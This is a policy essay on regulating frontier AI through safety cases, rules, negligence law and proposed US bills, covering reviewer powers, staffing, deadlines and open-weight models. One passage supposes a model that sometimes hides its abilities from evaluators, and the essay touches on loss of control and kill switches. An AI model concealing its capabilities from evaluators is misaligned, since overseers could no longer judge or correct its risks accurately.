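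**Rules are still hard to specify**, even for biological weapons, which developers have studied more than most risks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that studies of whether AI helps people plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the AI with, and how they score the plans. In their own study for Amazon, people with little training planned attacks with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The model gave some expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Radiological weapons were the only kind for which it made plans materially better than those of people using ordinary internet search. A rule based on the quality of the instructions could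 therefore have restricted the model's help with all four kinds of weapon, while a rule based on improvement in the plans would have restricted only its help with radiological ones.

Rules are hard to change when they are written into statute, because legislatures take far longer to amend a law than developers take to release a new model. But a legislature can let an agency update the technical details, so this is mainly a reason not to name specific tests in statutes.

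**Developers know more than regulators.** The gap has narrowed for testing. Outside researchers at SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and found that it beat every model they had previously tested on three of their four knowledge benchmarks (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Governments can also test some models without relying on the developer's results, as AISI and CAISI did with a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Developers still know much more about their unreleased models and how they trained them. They also control what most outsiders can examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* notes that companies often decide the scope of outside biological testing.

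**The risk is high.** In 2024 Buhl and colleagues said only that this was possible, because experts disagreed. The evidence is now stronger. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give such people significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It has moved on to testing whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. Nobody has shown how often such help would lead to an attack, but the possible harm is large enough to justify an expensive review.

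Few companies train the most capable closed models, but many more now publish open-weight models that are close behind or, in some areas, equal. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, matched Claude Mythos 5 when AISI tested both on simulated corporate networks. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. A regulator in London or Washington can't easily make Moonshot submit a safety case. Even a willing developer would find it hard to write one, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't ban users, patch jailbreaks or withdraw it. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their example.

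The largest developers can afford safety cases. Even one that cost several million dollars would be a small part of the budget for a frontier model. A small company that adapts an open-weight model may not be able to afford one, and could give up or move to another jurisdiction.

Open-weight models also create a problem with the risk limit. In the invented case, the company counts only the risk that its own model adds. Suppose someone has already published an equally capable model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The 20 attackers can use that one, so the annual risk is already about 1 in 50, and the company's model adds almost nothing. It would pass even with weak safeguards, as would every similar model after it, although the total risk is 20 times the limit. The regulator could instead measure added risk against the level before the open model existed, but it would then refuse models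 that make little difference to safety.

The 2024 judgement therefore still holds for the few companies that control access to the most capable models, but it is much weaker for open-weight developers. For their models, a government may do better with specific rules for the companies it can regulate, such as requiring anyone who hosts a capable model within its borders to screen requests for help with weapons.

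### How to combine rules and safety cases

For the virus model, the regulator could require a safety case as well as the filter, the identity checks, strong protection of the weights and prompt incident reports. The company would have to follow the rules however clever its argument, and a good test score would not excuse it from making that argument. Hopkins notes that regulators in existing safety case regimes can still set rules, for example on which incidents companies must report, and can enforce the technical standards that a company names in its own case. A minimum set of rules would also limit how much a captured reviewer could concede.

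This works only if officials choose the right risks to cover with rules. Rules suit safeguards that nearly every expert would want regardless of how a model works, such as protecting the weights from theft. A limit on how much a model may help with biology is a poor fit for a rule while researchers still disagree about how to measure that help.

The balance can also change over time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision, urgently building up the regulator, and probably relying more on rules later. Their advice depends partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible when a company's experts present a clear argument and the regulator's experts only have to find its weak points. But a regulator with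 too few experts to follow the argument might do better with a simple test it can enforce. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules may be better if people reject their assumptions.

A regulator can also use safety cases to write rules. Suppose it accepts the company's case for its virus model, and a year later ten other companies have equally capable models. The regulator could publish the safeguards and tests that persuaded it, so that these companies could follow them instead of each writing a new argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest replacing safety cases with rules in this way as the frontier advances.

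The FSA made this less rigid by approving guidance written by industry bodies and treating it as a "shield" but not a "sword". A firm that followed the guidance had some protection from enforcement, but the FSA would not punish a firm just for doing something else. An AI regulator could do the same and still let a developer argue for a better method. It should also give the guidance an expiry date, because safeguards that worked against last year's jailbreaks may not work against this year's. It should check, too, that the guidance suits companies other than the one that wrote the original safety case, because otherwise that company would be setting the rules for its rivals.

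A more cautious option is to make developers submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to reject them. The EU's model reports come close to this. The regulator would see how companies reason, learn to review their arguments and find out which practices should become rules. But a company that knows nobody can stop the release has little reason to write a good case, and officials who find a dangerous flaw can only ask for changes. The law could address this by setting in advance when the power to reject would begin, for example after two years or when any developer reports that its model has crossed a particular capability threshold.

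### Using a safety case to judge negligence

A regulator or court can also use a safety case after something goes wrong. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. The safety case is most useful for judging whether the company took reasonable care, because it records what the company knew and why it thought the risk was acceptable. If the virus model helped someone carry out an attack, a court could ask why the company had assumed that only one attacker in 50 would persevere.

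The result depends on how the law defines the duty. Hopkins explains that when British courts decide what was "reasonably practicable", they may look to good industry practice. A company that falls short of that practice will struggle to defend itself, but one that meets it can still lose if a safer method was reasonably practicable. This rule is helpful for AI, where common practice may be poor because every company is in a hurry.

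American workplace safety law has a weaker general duty, which covers recognised hazards that are causing or "likely to cause" death or serious harm. Hopkins points out that this duty is very hard to apply to industries that rely on several layers of protection, because an accident remains unlikely even if a company leaves one layer out. The same is true of frontier AI. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous request in ten. Together they let through one in 1,000. If the developer drops one to save money, the other two let through one in 100, ten times as many, but the developer can still truthfully say that any particular request is unlikely to cause a death. A duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution would make it much easier to hold the developer responsible.

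Courts would also have to avoid judging with hindsight. If a company honestly estimates a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster and the disaster happens, this doesn't prove that the estimate was careless. A court that treated every candid statement of risk as an admission of fault would encourage companies to write less candid safety cases.

Even a well-designed negligence law can't replace a decision before release. If an attack killed 10,000 people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the damages would total $50 billion. Many developers could not pay that, so the threat of liability would give them too little reason to prevent the attack.

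## What powers, staff and procedures would a reviewing regulator need?

A regulator that reviews models before release will approve some unsafe ones and reject some safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe, and the regulator rejects 10 per cent of the 80 safe ones. It approves 72 safe models, plus any unsafe models it fails to catch.

| Share of unsafe models the regulator catches | Unsafe models approved | All models approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
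|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18 | 18 + 72 = 90 | 18/90 = 20 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 6 | 6 + 72 = 78 | 6/78 = 7.7 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1 | 1 + 72 = 73 | 1/73 = 1.4 per cent |

The regulator in the first row does no better than one that rejects a tenth of all models at random. Its approved models are as dangerous on average as the submitted ones, but people may trust them more because an official has approved them, as happened with the Nimrod.

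Nobody knows what share of the flaws in frontier AI safety cases reviewers would catch. A regulator could estimate the share for its own reviewers by planting flaws in realistic safety cases and counting how many they find.

The results also depend on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a company keeps resubmitting the same unsafe model, and each review is independent. A regulator that catches 70 per cent of unsafe models would have a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of approving it within three attempts. For a regulator that catches 95 per cent, the chance would be 14 per cent. The regulator should therefore keep its objections on file and make the company explain what it has changed since the last attempt.

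### What the current proposals would create

Members of the US Congress have made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

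*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The fourth proposal in the table is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint it published in June. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes that version's procedures.

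| Proposal | What the developer must provide | Who checks it | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | An outside auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed private verifier | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | The model, for evaluation before release | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each release |
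| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A safety framework, incident reports and a model that meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, who can block a release or issue an emergency order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The model, evaluation results and an explanation of why the remaining risks are acceptable | CAISI, along with outside auditors and assessors | Nobody, since CAISI could only recommend changes |

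OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to requiring a safety case, because a company would have to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". But the blueprint gives the regulator no power to reject a bad explanation. The three bills would give the government that kind of power but rely mainly on tests, reports and standards. Congress could combine the two approaches by making an adequate safety case a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act, or one of the government standards under the SAFE AI Act.

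Britain has no comparable bill. *Guardrails for growth*, a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified gaps in proof of safety before release and in independent verification of safety claims. AISI can't fill either gap while developers are free to refuse it access. By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027.

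### Getting the documents and the model

A reviewer needs the full safety case, the data behind it and access to the model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers' private verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. The Act also required the new regulator to set up a secure way to receive the verifiers' reports and protect trade secrets in them.

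OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that these categories could cover almost anything. The annual audit wouldn't catch excessive redactions, because the auditor would only check whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan wants companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and wants someone to settle disputes over what they may remove.

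The regulator also needs help from the rest of government. Other agencies hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that would make its tests more realistic. But according to Khan, the government does not yet have usable clearances and channels for passing this information to a body in the Commerce Department. If a law gave the regulator power over developers but no right to other agencies' time, its tests would be weaker than those the government could run.

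After release, the regulator depends on companies to report problems, so the law has to define a reportable incident, which can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan found that officials had still not settled on a definition by June 2026. The July FRONTIER Act put its definition in the bill itself and counted any loss of control of a frontier model. California counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would have been more likely to trigger a report under the federal bill.

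### What counts as safe enough?

The July FRONTIER Act required a private verifier to judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk. Most sketches of safety cases instead set a fixed limit on risk. The Act's test could permit a very dangerous model. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass with any annual chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, because the expected loss would be less than $50 billion a year.

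A regulator has good reason to consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. A model that finds flaws in software might prevent more cyberattacks than it enables, and a regulator that looked only at the harm would ban it. But the developer supplies much of the information about benefits and has an incentive to be optimistic. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would die in a catastrophe. A law could set a limit on risk that applies whatever the benefits, and let the regulator weigh benefits only below that limit.

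Verifiers would have proposed their own tests and methods for judging developers. To get a licence, each verifier would have had to submit a plan that the regulator found adequate in every part. The regulator would have revoked the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. It would also have done so if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception would have given verifiers a strong reason to record problems in writing. However, the regulator could have approved different methods for different verifiers, and a developer could have hired the verifier whose method suited its model.

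In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits, in a letter hosted by ARI (2026). Companies could still heavily influence government standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using figures the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous. Some help from industry is unavoidable because it has most of the expertise, so she recommends that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decisions on the text.

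Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), publishes the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. Companies therefore know what kind of argument to prepare, and outsiders can criticise the principles even when they can't read a particular case.

### What happens when the regulator runs out of time?

OpenAI wants a statutory deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked the staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan describes this as "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission".

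The illustration at the start of this section shows how much that rule could matter. Suppose a regulator catches 95 per cent of unsafe models but finishes only half of its 100 reviews on time. Among the 50 models it reviews, it approves 36 safe ones and, on average, half an unsafe one. The other 50, including 10 unsafe ones, go on sale without a decision. In total, 86.5 models are released, of which 10.5, or about 12 per cent, are unsafe. A regulator that caught only 70 per cent but finished every review would do better, with 7.7 per cent of released models unsafe.

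The rule would also reward developers for slowing the regulator down. A company could submit thousands of disorganised pages and answer questions late, then release its model when the deadline passed. The law could prevent this by pausing the deadline whenever the regulator is waiting for the company.

Under the opposite rule, nobody could release a model until the regulator decided. The regulator would then have little reason to hurry, and any shortage of staff would delay developers' releases. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. If the extension also ran out, the developer could perhaps sell the model to a small group of known customers until the regulator finished.

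### When does a developer have to come back?

A developer has to submit a new safety case when a change could make the old one wrong. The July FRONTIER Act required a new transparency report after a "substantial modification", such as letting customers train the model further, publishing its weights or adding a feature that calls for reassessing catastrophic risk. The regulator would have had 180 days to write detailed criteria.

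That definition covered changes in how the developer deploys a model, which left some doubt about whether it included a model that becomes more capable through extra training while the product looks the same to customers. Criteria based on capability would remove the doubt. For example, a developer could be required to return to the regulator whenever a new version scores materially higher on any test its safety case relies on.

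The bill's coverage thresholds were also too rigid. The regulator could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but could not lower it as training became more efficient.

The bill would have required a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies met these thresholds. Good reviews are easier with so few companies, but a company with one very capable model and little revenue would have been exempt.

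The SAFE AI draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. OpenAI's mandatory evaluation would come only before public release, although outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use. A periodic assessment might come months after a company starts using such a model to build the next one.

### Stopping a model, and appealing

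The July FRONTIER Act had the most detailed published procedure for stopping a model:

1. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem.
3. A final order required a written finding and lasted up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
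4. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.
5. The Secretary had to lift the order once the developer met the conditions in it or the risk had passed.

An order could cover development, release or internal use. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and a company that disobeyed one could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

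This would be much fairer than the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in the summer, for which the government had published no criteria. Under the July bill, federal officials could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure.

The disadvantage is that the government would have had to prove danger. The bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". If evaluators found that a new model sometimes hid its abilities, and nobody could say how dangerous those abilities were, a regulator reviewing a safety case could refuse approval because the developer had not shown the model was safe, but a Commerce Secretary who needed evidence of an impending catastrophe probably could not issue an order.

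Emergency orders are better suited to models in use, whose developers have already made their case. For new models, a regulator needs the power to withhold approval, which the MONITOR Act would provide. The SAFE AI draft includes a power to block releases. It also includes emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

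It also goes further than any earlier bill in regulating the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A company also has to be technically able to obey an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). That would be practical for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

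A law that gives the government new powers can also limit the ones it already has. In June Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed. By October the company was circulating a draft bill. According to an opinion piece by Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Legislators should check any bill for this problem. If a new law becomes the only way to stop a model and sets too high a standard of proof, the government could end up with less power than before.

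### How many people would it take, and who would pay?

The existing AI bodies have very different resources. AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Khan estimated that a House draft from June 2026 implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also did work unrelated to the safety of frontier models.

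The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has reviewed safety cases for decades, has roughly 700 staff and costs about £100 million a year. It oversees dozens of nuclear sites, so a regulator for a handful of AI developers could be much smaller.

If five developers each submitted three major models a year, the regulator would have 15 reviews to do. If each review took ten people three months, and each person cost £200,000 a year, one review would cost £500,000. All 15 would cost £7.5 million and need about 38 full-time staff. If management, research and incident response doubled the total to £15 million, each developer's share would be £3 million, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

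A regulator would find it harder to recruit skilled people than to get funding. Khan notes that running tests takes far less computing power than training a model, so the main costs are secure facilities for classified work and experts who could earn more in industry. OpenAI suggests special hiring rules, like those the US government used for its semiconductor programme, and temporary government posts for industry researchers. The hiring rules would speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap.

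Most people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer and may want to do so again. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move between developers and the regulator. A regulator overseeing five developers could bar a reviewer from judging a former employer for two years and still assign that person to the other four.

With so few developers, the government may not need private assessors. Governments usually bring them in when officials have too much work, and Khan argues that a government team could start sooner and be more independent. The SAFE AI draft uses a government team, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers. The workload will grow if developers release more versions and use more models internally, so a government that starts with its own staff may later need outside help.

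ONR recovers nearly all of its costs from the nuclear industry, mostly by charging companies for the work it does on their sites. Charging AI developers this way would give them a reason to write clearly, because a confused safety case would take longer to review and so cost them more. The fees would have to be compulsory. A regulator with only five companies paying fees would also need a reserve, since it could lose a fifth of its income if one left the market.

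### Would review cause too much delay?

Companies now release frontier models so often that a three-month review could take up much of the time before the next release. The review would delay useful products, as well as improvements that make a model safer, such as a better safeguard. A regulator should let developers install safety fixes immediately and should review them afterwards.

A regulator can save time on larger changes by starting its review early. A developer that begins its safety case while planning a training run could submit the parts about security, monitoring and acceptable risk months before the model is ready, leaving mainly the test results for the end. This would not help with abilities the developer discovers late, but a delay is most worthwhile for those.

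New laws can also take effect too slowly. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but the government would not yet have regular reviews to show when those powers were needed. Reviewers could use the 18 months to practise on real safety cases.

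### Would it shut out smaller companies?

The cost of review could protect the largest developers from competition. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether the cost keeps start-ups out depends on which developers the law requires to undergo review and who pays for it.

Legislators can set fees according to revenue, so that a small company with a very capable model pays little but still has to submit a safety case. Writing the case would remain expensive, though public templates would help. Exempting small companies entirely would be riskier, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue.

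### Would it give the government too much power?

An official who can block any frontier model can also use that power to favour friendly companies, or to threaten a developer that refuses an unrelated government request. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would hold this power. OpenAI would deny CAISI a veto, to avoid having a single government censor between a company and its customers. Khan accepts that reason as legitimate, but points out that denying the veto also removes the only means of blocking a release. A company could release a model against CAISI's advice, and neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo a catastrophe.

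The best protection against abuse by officials is a procedure that leaves a record. Published criteria, written reasons, expiry dates, hearings and reports to Congress would make it harder for an official to stop a model for a bad reason. They would do less to prevent an official from approving a dangerous model as a favour, because the developer would have no reason to appeal. An inspector general or an opposition politician with access to the confidential file could look for approvals that the reviewers had advised against.

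States can provide another check. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". OpenAI prefers a single national system, which would be cheaper to comply with. Khan worries that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI was ready to evaluate models, developers would for a time face neither state rules nor federal evaluation.

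Some opponents of a strong regulator would prefer independent monitors inside each company. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called that one of the most promising ideas before he introduced his bill, but argued that the law had to require every company to have them. Monitors can tell the government about a problem sooner, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

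### What about developers abroad?

A national regulator cannot inspect a laboratory in another country, but it can control what companies sell in its own market. It could refuse approval to a foreign developer that didn't submit a safety case, and stop domestic cloud companies from hosting its model. Governments can also use their buying power. OpenAI proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, including through products that rely on them.

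None of this would stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. The developer often can't see how people use those copies, so it may not learn of incidents it should report. Reviewing domestic models is still useful while they are the most capable, since they could do the most harm. It becomes less useful as foreign open-weight models catch up.

Most of the developers Britain wants to regulate are American, and they might release a model in Britain late, or not at all, rather than go through a second full review. Aviation regulators reduce duplicate work by relying on much of each other's reviews, and Britain could do the same with an American regulator. Britain would need to see the safety case and the American reviewers' objections as well as the final decision, because a model that meets American safety criteria might not meet British ones. The US government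 would have to agree to share those files, which is doubtful because in September it asked for new models to be withheld from AISI.
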